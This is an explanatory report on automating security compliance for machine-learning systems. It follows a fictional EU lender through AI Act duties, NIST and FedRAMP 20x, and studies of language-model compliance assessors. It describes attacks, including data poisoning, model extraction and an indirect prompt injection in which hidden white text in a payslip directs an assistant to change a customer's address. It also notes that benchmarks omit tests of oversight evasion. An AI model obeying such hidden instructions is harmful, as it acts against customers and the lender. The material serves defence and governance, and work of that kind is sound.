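# Automating security governance and compliance advice for machine-learning systems, and where human judgement is needed

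## Security governance for a deployed machine-learning system

Security governance means deciding which security risks an organisation accepts, which rules and controls apply to its systems, and who answers for the result. A control is a technical or organisational safeguard that reduces a security risk, such as encrypting the files that hold a model or reviewing every quarter who can open them. Organisations did this work for payroll databases and web servers long before they ran machine learning. Machine learning complicates it because a model's behaviour comes from its training data, so an attacker who alters that data can change what the system does without changing its code.

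Security governance means keeping a system working as intended while someone tries to make it fail. It includes compliance, which means meeting the requirements of a law, standard or contract and being able to show it. "AI governance" is usually a broader term. *Never compromise with vulnerabilities* (Jiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 300 references, uses it to cover bias, factual errors and the allocation of legal responsibility as well. Much of the daily work of security governance is reading, comparing and recording, which is why people want software to do it.

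### A lender and its two systems

A fictional lender offers consumer loans in the European Union and runs two machine-learning systems. The first is a credit-scoring model, which the lender built itself from records of past loans and retrains on newer ones. It takes an applicant's income, debts and repayment history and returns a score. The second is a chat assistant built on an outside vendor's language model (a model trained on large amounts of text to produce text). The assistant reads the payslips and bank statements that customers upload, answers their questions, and can change account settings such as a postal address or a payment date.

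Four kinds of attack matter most here.

Data poisoning corrupts what a model learns. For example, a fraud ring could take out a few hundred small loans under one employer's name and repay them all on time. After the next retraining, the model would treat that employer's staff as safe borrowers, and the ring could then apply for large loans.

Adversarial examples, also called evasion, alter the input rather than the model. *SecMLOps* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes them as subtly modified inputs that look normal to a human but still produce a wrong prediction. For example, an applicant might split one debt into three entries because the model scores three small debts more favourably than one large one.

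In model extraction, an attacker copies a lender's model by submitting thousands of invented applications, recording the scores and training a second model to reproduce them. The lender loses trade secrets, and the attacker gains a private copy on which to practise evading the original. *Trustworthy Distributed Machine Learning in Cloud-Edge-IoT Systems* (Dang, Alfatemi and colleagues, 2026) points out that attackers can also query a deployed model to infer whether a particular person's record was in its training data.

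Indirect prompt injection hides instructions in a document. A payslip might contain an instruction for the assistant to change the customer's postal address, written in white text on a white background so that a human reader doesn't see it. The language model receives the payslip and the lender's own instructions as one run of text and has no reliable way to determine which parts to follow.

The usual vocabulary comes from *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the current final edition of a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). According to the OECD's policy catalogue, it covers evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks on predictive models such as the credit scorer. For generative models, it adds supply-chain attacks, direct and indirect prompt injection, misuse and the security of agents, meaning models that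 can take actions in other software. Hamin and four co-authors (2026) have drafted a successor, also titled *Adversarial Machine Learning*, which is open for comment until 18 December 2026. According to the NIST (2026) bulletin announcing the draft, it focuses on attacks on agentic systems. The lender's assistant became an agentic system when it gained permission to change an address.

### The jobs, in order

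Somebody at the lender has to do each of the following.

1. List the systems. The inventory covers both models, the data behind them, the outside vendor and every permission the assistant holds. Nobody protects a permission that nobody has written down.
2. Find the rules that apply. The two systems fall under different parts of EU law, and business partners add terms of their own by contract.
3. Choose controls. For the assistant, the lender might strip invisible text from uploads and phone the customer before any change of address. For the credit model, it might cap the number of applications from one source.
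4. Gather evidence, that is, the records, configurations, test results and documents that show whether a control exists and works.
5. Assess. A person or a program compares the evidence with the requirement and reaches a judgement. Whether every administrator logs in with a second factor has a yes-or-no answer. Whether the lender's security is "appropriate" does not.
6. Watch and adapt. Staff or software look for new attacks and change the defences to meet them.
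7. Respond to incidents. If the white-text payslip gets through, the lender has to stop the assistant, find the affected accounts, restore the addresses and warn the customers.
8. Accept residual risk, the risk that remains once the controls are in place. Phoning customers is slow, so the lender may do it for addresses and skip it for payment dates. A named person should sign for that gap.
9. Report to the board, to auditors, to regulators and sometimes to customers.

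The order is a little misleading, because the sixth job keeps sending the lender back to the earlier ones. Jiang and colleagues found across the work they surveyed that defences tuned to a fixed set of attacks often weaken against attackers who adapt. Before launch, they recommend threat modelling and adaptive red teaming (attacking one's own system, and changing the attack as the defence changes). After launch, they recommend logging injection attempts, tracking how often attacks succeed, and having set procedures for escalating incidents and applying patches. NIST takes a similar position on different grounds. In June 2026, it announced a mathematical proof that extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI, and presented the proof as support for a security model of continuous monitoring and updating (NIST, 2026). On that view, the lender's launch assessment starts to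 become outdated immediately.

Zhang and colleagues propose eight roles for security governance. Among them, business stakeholders set the security strategy and oversee policy, data engineers look after the data pipeline, and a dedicated machine-learning security engineer runs tests and handles incidents. The researchers developed the scheme on a pedestrian-detection system, so it is a sensible template but doesn't show how lenders divide the work. At a small lender, one person may hold four of the roles, and that person is the most likely buyer of automation.

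### Three tasks for software

Vendors tend to sell "automated governance" as one product. Three different tasks hide under the label, and they fail in different ways.

Compliance advice means telling an organisation which requirements apply to it, how to meet them and whether its evidence shows that it has. In the lender's case, a program might read the access records for the credit model and report that two former employees can still download it. If the program wrongly reports that everything is in order, the error can go unnoticed until an auditor or an attacker finds it.

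Defence adaptation means changing filters, detectors, permissions or the model itself in response to new attacks. Mistakes show quickly. A filter that is too strict blocks honest customers within minutes, and one that is too loose lets the next attack through.

Governance itself means making decisions such as how much fraud to tolerate for the sake of faster loans, whether the assistant should be able to change addresses at all, and who takes the blame. Software can supply figures for these decisions, but testing the evidence can't establish which choice is right, since two competent lenders with the same facts may choose differently and each will bear the consequences.

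### Where the requirements come from

The main law is the EU AI Act, which puts its heaviest duties on uses it classes as high-risk. Annex III lists such uses, including judging a person's creditworthiness. Under the Act, a provider develops a system and places it on the market or puts it into service under its own name, while a deployer uses a system under its own authority. The lender built and uses its own scoring model, so it is both, and the two articles that matter most for security apply to it as a provider.

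The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 9* page requires a risk-management system throughout the product's life. The provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, estimate them under both intended use and foreseeable misuse, add any risks found by monitoring after launch, and adopt measures against them. Before launch, the provider must test the product against metrics and probabilistic thresholds set in advance. The measures must leave a residual risk that "is judged to be acceptable", but the sentence does not specify who makes that judgement or on what scale.

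Article 15 requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and maintain it throughout their life, according to the European Commission's *Article 15* page. Where appropriate, the technical measures must address data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and model flaws. This list matches the threats to the credit model well. It doesn't name prompt injection, but the article's general duty to resist outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to alter a system's use or outputs seems broad enough to include it. Article 15 also covers theft of the scoring model, as an attack on confidentiality. Such theft fits awkwardly among Article 9's risks to people because it hurts mainly the lender.

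These duties do not apply yet. They were due on 2 August 2026, until the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them a few days beforehand. The new dates are:

- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring, which the leasing trade body Leaseurope calls stand-alone systems
- 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in the regulated products that Annex I covers

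The recitals of the amending law cite late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities as reasons for the amendment. The missing standards are the bigger problem for the lender because they would define "appropriate" more precisely.

A high-risk system already in service before the date its duties take effect is exempt until its design changes significantly, although providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. If the lender's scoring model has been running since 2025 and a poisoning attack in 2028 forces a rebuild, the rebuild would probably count as a significant change, and the full set of duties would apply during the emergency. Routine retraining on newer loans seems less likely to count, but someone has to decide whether it does, and an automated defence that keeps altering the model makes that decision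 harder.

The chat assistant has the most exposed permissions, but it is not on the high-risk list as long as it only answers questions and changes settings, so Articles 9 and 15 do not apply to it. The Act's transparency rules have applied to it since 2 August 2026, as the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* shows, and they require that customers be able to tell they are talking to a machine. Older law fills part of the security gap. The General Data Protection Regulation already requires appropriate security for personal data in both systems, and a lender that is a bank must also follow the EU's rules on digital resilience in finance. Some duties also fall on managers personally.

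NIST's guidance is voluntary for a private lender, and most of the part written for AI is unfinished. Its general Cybersecurity Framework, which the law blog Inside Privacy describes as voluntary, sets out outcomes an organisation should reach. A draft companion for AI sorts these outcomes under three headings: securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and thwarting attacks that use AI (NIST, 2025). NIST's *Cyber AI Profile* project was still reviewing comments on the draft after three working sessions in spring 2026.

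More practical for the lender, once they exist, will be the control overlays. An overlay takes NIST's large catalogue of security controls, SP 800-53, and selects and adjusts the ones that suit a particular kind of system. NIST's *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* project plans five: for language-model assistants, predictive models, single agents, groups of agents, and developers. The lender would need at least two of them. A discussion draft for predictive models, from NIST (2026), appeared in January, and the project was still in development in October. Organisations may borrow as many or as few of the suggestions as suit them, NIST adds. (The odd title follows a September 2026 executive order that told US agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence". The subject matter is the same.)

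ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard, requires an information security management system, which is a documented routine for assessing risks, choosing controls, checking that they work and correcting them. Its annex lists 93 controls, and the organisation must justify each one it includes or leaves out. ISO/IEC 42001 applies the same management approach to AI and adds an assessment of how a system may affect people and society. Both standards cover the lender's management processes, but neither sets a minimum level for how well the credit model resists evasion.

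A SOC 2 report is an independent accountant's opinion on a company's controls, measured against criteria from the AICPA, the American accountants' institute. Security is always in scope, while availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy are optional. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on one date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. The lender will mostly encounter SOC 2 when the vendor of its language model sends it a report. A clean report is useful evidence about the vendor's staff access and backups, but the assistant could still follow instructions hidden in white text in a payslip.

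| Source | Standing for the lender | Who checks | What the lender can show |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 9 and 15 | Law | The lender itself, then public authorities | A declaration of conformity with technical documentation |
| NIST guidance | Voluntary | Nobody, unless a contract provides for it | Its own account of which suggestions it follows |
| ISO/IEC 27001 and 42001 | Voluntary | A certification body | A certificate |
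| SOC 2 | Voluntary | An independent accountant | A report with an opinion |

The lender checks itself under the AI Act because, within Annex III, outside assessment bodies currently have a role only for biometric systems. The entry "voluntary" means only that no statute requires the ISO standard. If a partner bank makes an ISO certificate a condition of its contract, the standard becomes obligatory for the lender, which will lose the bank's business if the certificate lapses.

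### Four levels of automation

Software can take part in any of the jobs above to very different degrees. We distinguish four levels and illustrate each with the same task, dealing with the payslip that carries hidden instructions.

- The machine informs. A screen lists today's uploads that contain text invisible to a human reader. An analyst opens the payslip, works out what the text is for and decides what to do.
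- The machine recommends. The software labels the payslip a probable prompt injection and proposes suspending the assistant's power to change settings on that account. The analyst decides, and makes the change herself.
- The machine acts after approval. The software has the suspension ready, and it takes effect when the analyst presses a button.
- The machine acts alone. The software suspends the permission the moment it detects the text and leaves an entry in a log, which the analyst may read that afternoon or never.

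A person decides at both the second and third levels, but the second takes more effort. An analyst who must carry out a change has to understand it at least well enough to do it, whereas at the third level the analyst only has to press a button, and people who see fifty such buttons a day may stop reading the text above them. The third and fourth levels differ in what happens when nobody is paying attention. If the analyst is away, a system that waits for approval leaves the assistant open to the attacker, while a system that acts alone may lock an honest customer out of her account because her employer's payroll software produces unusual PDFs.

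The level of automation is set for each task, so one organisation will normally use several levels at once. The lender could reasonably let a filter quarantine uploads on its own while its compliance software only recommends actions. Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight of high-risk systems, limits this choice in some cases. Accepting residual risk is the task that fits these levels least well, because a program can record that the lender accepts the risk from the exposed payment dates, but it cannot bear the loss or answer to a regulator afterwards.

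## Turning security requirements into automatic checks

An automatic check is a requirement written as code that returns pass or fail when run on evidence. One line in the lender's security policy is "model files are encrypted and only named staff can read them". Turning this line into a working check takes six steps.

1. Find the text that binds the lender, whether in a law, a standard, a contract or, as here, an internal policy.
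2. Restate it as a precise condition. Every stored file that holds the credit model's parameters is encrypted, and every account that can open one belongs to somebody on an approved list.
3. Work out which evidence would settle the condition: a list of the files, the storage settings, the access permissions and the approved list itself.
4. Write code that fetches this evidence and tests the condition.
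5. Run the code, which returns a pass or a fail.
6. Report the result, with the time and the file concerned, to someone who can act on it.

The first three steps need somebody who understands the policy, but a programmer can do the last three alone. A failed check changes nothing by itself. CNCF, a foundation for cloud software, separates evaluation from enforcement in its maturity model for automated governance. In the lender's case, the check reports that a former employee can read the model, and the lender decides separately whether software should revoke the access.

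For the encryption requirement, the code might look like this.

```
allowed = read_list("credit-model-readers")
files   = inventory.find(system = "credit-scoring", type = "model")

if files is empty:
    return ERROR "no model files found"

for file in files:
    if not file.encrypted:
        return FAIL file, "not encrypted"
    for account in storage.accounts_that_can_read(file):
        if account not in allowed:
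            return FAIL file, account

return PASS
```

If this check ran every night, it would find by the next morning that two former employees can still download the credit model. Someone has to decide whether a backup copy counts as a model file, and whether an administrator who could grant himself access counts as a reader. Competent engineers would mostly agree on the answers, and the lender can settle them once. The line about an empty list is important because without it the check would pass if it found nothing to inspect.

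Now take Article 15 of the AI Act, which requires an "appropriate level" of cybersecurity.

```
threat    = ?
metric    = ?
threshold = ?

if metric(credit_model, threat) <= threshold:
    return PASS
return FAIL
```

The article lists attacks but doesn't specify a metric, a threshold, or how strong an attack the lender must withstand. Suppose the lender's security engineer fills the gaps as follows.

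```
threat    = 300 fake loans under one employer's name, all repaid on time
metric    = share of the ring's later applications that the retrained
            model approves and the clean model would have refused
threshold = 2%
```

She runs the test on a copy of the model, gets 1.4%, and the check passes. A colleague thinks a fraud ring could afford 1,000 loans, so he changes that number, gets 9%, and the check fails. (The figures are invented.) The model, the law and the program are the same in both runs, and neither engineer has made a programming mistake. They disagree about how much money attackers have and how much fraud the lender should tolerate. A third engineer might test something other than poisoning, such as whether applicants can raise their scores by splitting one debt into three.

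The person who picks the threat, the metric and the threshold makes the judgement that Article 15 calls for. The check applies that judgement every night, and will still apply it in three years, when fraud rings may be much larger. The lender should therefore store the choice next to the code, with a name, a date and the reasons, so that an auditor can question the 300 loans as well as the 1.4%.

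### Rules, standards and the case for computation

Lawyers would describe the difference between the two requirements as one between a rule and a standard. A rule settles in advance what counts as a breach, as a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour does, while a standard, such as a duty to drive at a speed that is safe for the conditions, leaves that question to whoever applies it to the case. Standards in this sense are unrelated to ISO standards, so the term used here is "open-ended requirement". Rules are easy to apply and predict, but they penalise some harmless conduct and miss some dangerous conduct. Open-ended requirements fit the case better, but it is less certain beforehand what will count as a breach. Legislators often have good reason to accept that uncertainty. Article 15 covers hiring tools and border-control systems as well as credit scoring, and it is hard to imagine one threshold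 that would suit them all.

The distinction bears directly on the ambitious claim Marino and Lane made in January, in *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026), that AI systems will realistically be able to meet AI regulation only by computation. They mention the expense of manual compliance, but their main point doesn't depend on it. Modern systems combine dozens of models, many from outside suppliers, with more training data than any team could read. Developers update these systems constantly, and some systems keep learning from the data they receive in use, so a system has changed by the time human assessors finish assessing it.

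Marino and Lane propose an algorithm with two parts. An "Inspector" checks at any given moment whether a system complies. If it doesn't, the Inspector passes the defect to a "Mechanic", which repairs the data, model or documentation and runs the Inspector again. For the lender, the Inspector would report which model file the two former employees can read and which provision their access breaches. The Mechanic would then revoke their access, and the loop would end with a second inspection.

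The Inspector needs complete and current information, because a missing fact can lead it to report a breach as a pass, and Marino and Lane regard a wrong finding of compliance as the worse error. It must answer quickly and name the faulty item and the provision breached, since a single score would not show the Mechanic where to start. The Mechanic's repairs should be ready to deploy without human testing, because waiting for a person loses some of the speed that justified the scheme.

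Most of this argument is persuasive for rules, because access lists change daily and nobody wants a person to keep rereading them. But it follows only that the lender must repeat its checks faster than people can, not that software can determine what to check for. Marino and Lane want an Inspector with high accuracy, precision and recall, and all three measures require a correct answer for comparison. The check for former employees has one, but the only correct answer for what counts as "appropriate" is a ruling by someone, such as a regulator, a court or a committee.

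Committees may supply more of these rulings. If Europe's delayed technical standards set a threshold for poisoning tests, Article 15 would be closer to a rule, and the Inspector could check more of it. People would still make the judgement, but they would make it once for many providers. A fixed threshold also has a drawback, because engineers could tune the credit model to withstand exactly 300 fake loans and leave it weak against everything else.

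### When a language model writes the checks

Someone still has to do the restating in step 2, and a statute may contain hundreds of conditions. To automate this step, Kim, Kwack and colleagues (2026), in *Code-as-Auditor*, had OpenAI's GPT-5 translate three laws into code: the EU AI Act, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act (PIPA).

For each provision, the model writes one condition for whether the provision applies to a case and another for whether the case complies. It also writes an "effect", which records how one provision changes another, such as when an exception removes a duty to obtain consent. The program reports a violation when the first condition is true and the second is false. A verifier, also a language model, grades each draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including whether every condition has a yes-or-no answer,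 whether the logic follows the article and whether the code is valid. The model that wrote the draft then revises it, for up to ten rounds.

Kim and colleagues' system then checks the conditions against the facts, using an idea from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen, who held that a norm is valid for certain persons, actions, times and places. The system splits each question into those four parts, and a condition holds only if the evidence supports every part that the law limits. A much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, answers each question with true, false or no evidence. In one Korean case, an agency outsourced facial images in June 2020 and disclosed this only in October 2021. A language model reasoning in ordinary prose accepted the disclosure as compliance, but the question about time revealed the delay.

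The researchers compared the system with five other methods, using the same small model to judge the cases for all of them. The F1 scores below, out of 100, combine recall (the share of real violations found) with precision (the share of reported violations that are real).

| Method | How it represents the law | EU AI Act | GDPR | PIPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | No intermediate form | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
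| CI Parameter | Five attributes of each information flow | 77.3 | 57.8 | 31.7 |
| Deontic Triplet | Who must or may do what | 69.0 | 43.0 | 29.4 |
| PolicyLR | Values for elementary statements | 48.0 | 47.0 | 40.1 |
| Semantic FOL | First-order logic | 87.6 | 51.9 | 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | Executable code | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

Code-as-Auditor scored highest on all three laws, with its largest lead on PIPA, the hardest. PIPA has 2.7 conditional branches for every statement of duty or permission, against 0.41 in the AI Act, and its test set came from 406 real decisions by the Korean regulator. Even so, the system's F1 on PIPA was only 55.3. With a recall of 80.0, that implies a precision of about 42%, so more than half of the violations it reported were ones the regulator had not found. A compliance team could use such a list as leads to follow up, but could not file it as an assessment.

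The AI Act score is much better, but it probably overstates how well the method works. The AI Act and GDPR cases came from an existing benchmark that mixes court cases and privacy policies with invented scenarios built from official compliance toolkits. The Act's high-risk duties don't apply yet, so its cases can hardly show how authorities enforce them. The score also averages over articles, so it doesn't show how the system handles a phrase like "appropriate level".

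Such phrases will probably cause trouble, because the method needs concrete conditions with yes-or-no answers. Given Article 15, the generator could write "is the level of cybersecurity appropriate?", which leaves the whole judgement to the small model that reads the case. Or it could invent a threshold that nobody at the lender or in the legislature chose. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their loop checks whether a provision has become a well-formed procedure, but not whether the code preserves the meaning of the law.

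Other results from the same work support some caution. Without the verification loop, the generated code was invalid and every score fell to zero, but running the loop for 14 rounds instead of 10 lowered the PIPA score by 16.3 points. The system scored 92.0% on a US telemarketing task and 82.7% on a US tax law task, while the best general-purpose models, asked directly, scored 90.7% and 81.3%. These gaps are about as large as the variation between runs. Newer models would probably raise all these scores and may narrow the gap between writing code and asking a model directly.

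Code-as-Auditor does not find a violation where the record contains no evidence on a point, because in a legal proceeding the accuser carries the burden of proof. An organisation that has to demonstrate its own compliance carries that burden itself. Before using the system on itself, a lender would therefore need to reverse this default, so that a check fails if, for example, the lender can't find its access logs.

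### OSCAL and FedRAMP 20x

Checks are more useful when other people's software can read the results. The Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL) is NIST's format for this. Elevate's *OSCAL*, a consultancy's guide, describes it as a standard for documenting, implementing and assessing controls in machine-readable form. In simplified form, the lender's record might read:

```
control:      SC-28, protection of information at rest
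system:       credit-scoring
implemented:  storage encryption, keys held by the security team
test:         nightly check of model files
result:       pass
```

A partner bank could load a thousand such records and list every system without a recent test. The format makes omissions easier to see, but a record can follow the format and still contain false entries.

The largest trial of this approach is FedRAMP, the US government's programme for vetting the cloud services that its agencies use. Under its older path, Rev5, a provider describes its controls in a security plan, an outside assessor audits them and an agency authorises the service. Teuscher (2025) reports in *Automating the RMF* that these plans run from 800 to more than 1,000 pages and that assessments happen once a year. FedRAMP 20x, launched in March 2025, replaces most of the narrative with a machine-readable file. It also replaces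 the long list of NIST controls with "Key Security Indicators", which are short statements of outcomes.

The programme has moved from pilot to formal rules. FedRAMP (2026) released its Consolidated Rules on 24 June 2026. The rules sort services into classes from A (entry level) to D (the most sensitive uses). Class C, which roughly matches the old "moderate" level, requires at least two automated methods of validation for every indicator and six months of historical results, though a new service may build that history after certification. Class D requires four methods and eighteen months of results. The provider remains accountable for the accuracy of the whole package, even when an outside tool supplied the information.

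*FedRAMP 20x picks up steam with first full ‘Class C’ certification* (Will, 2026) reported on 3 November that the AI company Perplexity was the first to earn a Class C certificate under the full rules. Seven services held Class A certificates. Twelve had pilot certificates in Class B and about fourteen in Class C, including OpenAI's ChatGPT. Nearly 100 more products had started the process, and nobody yet held a Class D certificate. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FedRAMP Releases Its Consolidated Rules for 2026* (2026), FedRAMP will stop accepting new Rev5 certifications on 11 June 2027, so new applicants will soon have little choice about which path to take.

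The pilots showed that providers can build such checks and that reviewing them takes time. The first pilot drew 26 complete submissions, but reviewers finished only 13 before it closed, according to FedRAMP's *20x Phase 1 Recap*. The recap describes the entries as ranging from extremely good to "terribly confusing". The second pilot had 14 qualifying submissions and a stricter requirement that automated validation cover at least 70% of the indicators, according to AWS, Amazon's cloud business. FedRAMP (2026) found that reviews went faster when providers had clearly defined what would make a check fail and when assessors had read the checks' code. Assessors were unsure how deeply to test.

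Teuscher, who led several pilot submissions, reports that one or two full-time engineers could prepare a submission using AI tools and earlier audits. This is encouraging, but he was a participant who had also worked for a vendor of compliance software, and his company already had much of the evidence. Neither of FedRAMP's recaps compares the security of services on the new and old paths. So far the programme has shown that automated validation is feasible and that providers want it, but not that it makes services safer.

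The wording of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* (2026) gives a fair idea of how much of the judgement has been automated. One indicator requires providers to log and monitor changes to the service, which a program can test. Others contain "appropriately" or "wherever reasonable", and one requires the provider to demonstrate executive support for its security goals. Several require a provider to keep reviewing the effectiveness of something, such as its staff training or incident procedures. Software can confirm that a review took place, but it can't easily determine whether the reviewer noticed anything.

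FedRAMP leaves much of the work of turning requirements into checks to the provider. An earlier version of FedRAMP's *Key Security Indicators* had each provider set its own goals for every indicator, with "clear pass/fail criteria". A provider could therefore set itself an easy test, and independent assessors guard against this. The pilot's rules, in FedRAMP's *Persistent Validation and Assessment*, required machine checks every three or seven days, depending on the level. Assessors had to examine whether those checks were effective and covered every resource. They also had to add expert judgement to the measurements and say where they had used each. They could not recommend for or against certification, because FedRAMP makes that decision itself.

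Providers on the old path have been less enthusiastic. When FedRAMP proposed machine-readable packages for them too, most commenters were deeply worried about the complexity, according to FedRAMP's *Initial Outcome from RFC-0024 Rev5 Machine-Readable Packages* (2026). In response, FedRAMP gave everyone more time and planned to require comprehensive machine-readable data only for Class D. The prediction in FedRAMP's *20x Key Security Indicators* (2025) that most of an assessment could run automatically covered only "simple cloud-native services". A lender with twenty-year-old loan software would find it harder to automate its assessment.

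### Collecting evidence, and what a signature proves

Every check above depends on evidence, and much of it is easy to gather automatically. A cloud provider's interface can list every storage location and account on request. A bill of materials (a list of a product's components) can record the version of the vendor's language model that the assistant runs on, the datasets that trained the credit model and the software libraries both systems use. Logs record who opened which file and when. These sources are usually better than a screenshot, which shows one setting at one moment chosen by the person who took it. The pilot rules barred assessors from relying on screenshots and other static output, except to test the process that produced them.

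The lender can also protect its records against later tampering. A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint, and changing one character of the file changes the fingerprint. If the lender signs the fingerprint with a secret key, anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this record. *AI Deployment Authorisation* (Saparning, 2026) proposes a licence for AI systems based on this method. Each piece of evidence gets a fingerprint and a timestamp, the collection gets its own fingerprint, and a signed certificate refers to the whole collection. The software does not score a system if a required type of evidence is missing.

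This would make it hard to rewrite an access log after a breach, but it would not ensure that the log was accurate or complete to begin with. Suppose a data scientist keeps an unencrypted copy of the credit model on a laptop that the inventory doesn't cover. The nightly check inspects the files it can find and returns a pass, which the lender signs. The signature is valid even though the copy violates the policy. Or suppose an engineer runs the poisoning test five times with different random samples and submits only the best result. Saparning's software could confirm that a test report is present, but could not detect that four others were missing.

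Signing a certificate also preserves any mistakes in the scoring. Saparning's default rule approves a system when the lowest of five scores, one of them for risk, reaches a threshold set for the jurisdiction and type of use. He defines the risk score as the expected probability and severity of harm. Taken literally, this would let a more dangerous system pass more easily, so higher scores presumably have to mean lower risk. A person reading the rule would notice the problem and ask about it, but a program would apply the rule as written and sign the certificate. Setting the threshold also requires judgement, as setting the lender's 2% did.

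Evidence from vendors is even harder to check. The lender can inspect its own storage, but it has to take the vendor's word for how the assistant's language model was trained. Marino and Lane note that verifying such claims without direct access to the data or model remains an open problem. Until it is solved, a signed statement mainly lets the lender hold the vendor responsible for its claims.

### What benchmark scores cover

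Benchmark results are among the easiest evidence to produce automatically. A program asks a model a fixed set of questions and calculates a percentage score, and vendors publish tables of these scores. Whether a score supports a claim of compliance depends on what the questions test.

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) measured this for the Code of Practice that accompanies the AI Act's duties for general-purpose models. The Code concerns the lender's vendor, not the lender. It lists 13 capabilities and 9 behavioural tendencies that developers of the most powerful models should evaluate. The researchers took six public benchmarks, with 194,955 questions between them, and asked which items on the list each question tested. Experts labelled a sample of 597 questions. A language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, agreed well with the experts on that sample, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities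 and 0.82 for tendencies (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). It then labelled the full set.

On average, 61.6% of a benchmark's relevant questions concerned the tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact) and 31.2% concerned unreliable performance, though a question can count in more than one category. Only 31 questions tested the ability to carry out cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, and 5 tested autonomy. None tested whether a model can evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or do AI research on its own.

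Even high coverage figures can be misleading. Many of the hallucination questions came from MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, where any wrong answer about a fact counted as a hallucination. "Harmful manipulation" appeared to have 88.2% coverage because Prandi and colleagues included questions on hallucination and social bias in that category. Only 642 questions tested whether a model could manipulate, persuade or deceive.

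The study left out coding benchmarks, and its six collections include none of the specialised tests for dangerous capabilities that some developers also run. It therefore shows what popular public benchmarks miss, but other tests may cover those gaps. The gap is wider for the lender than the counts suggest, because the 31 cybersecurity questions test a model's ability to attack other systems, not its ability to resist attack. To find out whether the assistant follows instructions written in white text on a payslip, the lender would have to plant such text in sample payslips, count how often the assistant complies, and decide what rate is acceptable.

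## Language models as compliance assessors

The checks in the previous section work only after someone has turned a word like "appropriate" into a number. A language-model assessor, which judges whether a document or system meets a requirement, can take the requirement in the law's own words. People are therefore most tempted to use one for the requirements that are hardest to write as code.

Suppose the lender wants to know whether its credit model meets Article 9's rule that testing must use metrics and thresholds set in advance. The documentation is 400 pages long. A typical assessor works as follows.

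1. Software cuts the documents into short passages and builds a searchable index of them.
2. The software retrieves the passages that seem relevant to the requirement. Muth and Margraf (2026), in *Probabilistic Agents in Deterministic Audits*, combine two kinds of search. One matches meaning, so that a query about thresholds can find a passage about "acceptance limits". The other matches exact words, which works better for product names and requirement numbers.
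3. The model receives the requirement, the retrieved passages and a scale for its answer.
4. The model returns a verdict, a short justification and the passages it relied on.
5. A person accepts the verdict or follows the citations and checks it.

An error at any of these steps can produce a wrong verdict. If the lender's engineers called their poisoning test a "fraud drill", the search may miss the report, and the model may then conclude that nobody ran a test. The model can also find the right passage and misjudge it, or cite a passage that doesn't exist.

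The verdicts are hard to evaluate. For an open-ended requirement such as Article 15, the best available benchmark is what qualified people conclude from the same documents, and they often disagree with each other.

### Agreement with legal experts

Marino, Hunter and colleagues (2026), in *AIReg-Bench*, built the first open test of how well language models assess compliance with the AI Act. They were motivated partly by cost, citing estimates that an assessment can take up to two and a half days and cost €7,500 per system. Because companies rarely publish their technical documentation, the researchers had a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, write documentation for the test.

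The model first invented AI systems for eight high-risk uses, including credit scoring, hiring and emergency dispatch. It then proposed ways each system could breach one article of the Act, following instructions to keep the breaches realistic and subtle. Finally, it wrote matching excerpts of technical documentation as the system's provider might have written them. The researchers steered a third of the 120 excerpts towards compliance and the rest towards a breach. Each excerpt concerns one of five articles: 9 (risk management), 10 (data), 12 (record-keeping), 14 (human oversight) or 15 (accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity).

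Three legal experts from a team of six law students, law graduates and qualified lawyers read each excerpt and scored its probability of compliance from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high). More than half of their 360 scores were 2, 3 or 4, so the experts often did not give a clear yes or no. They also rated how plausible the excerpts were as real company documents, and the median rating was 4 out of 5.

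Ten language models then did the same task with nearly the same instructions. Each received the excerpt, a description of the system and the text of the article. Only the experts could consult other sources. Neither the experts nor the models had to search 400 pages, so the test covers only the third and fourth steps of the procedure above.

The main measure was quadratically weighted kappa, which compares the actual disagreement between two sets of scores with the disagreement that chance would produce.

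```
kappa = 1 - (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)
```

The disagreement between two scores is the square of their gap, so a gap of one point counts as 1 and a gap of four points counts as 16. Observed disagreement is the average disagreement between the expert and model scores for the same excerpt, taken over all excerpts. Expected disagreement is the average after pairing every expert score with every model score, whichever excerpts they belong to. The standard formula also divides each square by 16, the largest possible value, but that cancels out. Perfect agreement gives 1, and a model that gave every excerpt a 3 would get 0.

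Here is an invented example with four excerpts.

| | A | B | C | D | Observed | Expected | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Experts' median | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | | | |
| Model X | 1 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 0.25 | 4.75 | 0.95 |
| Model Y | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 4.00 | 5.00 | 0.20 |

Both models match the experts on three excerpts out of four, so they have the same percentage of correct answers. Model X scores excerpt B one point higher than the experts did. Model Y gives the top score to a system that the experts thought almost certainly broke the law, which sharply lowers its kappa.

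The next table gives each model's error, which is the average distance, in points, between its scores and the experts' median. The last two columns give the shares of excerpts that the model scored above and below that median.

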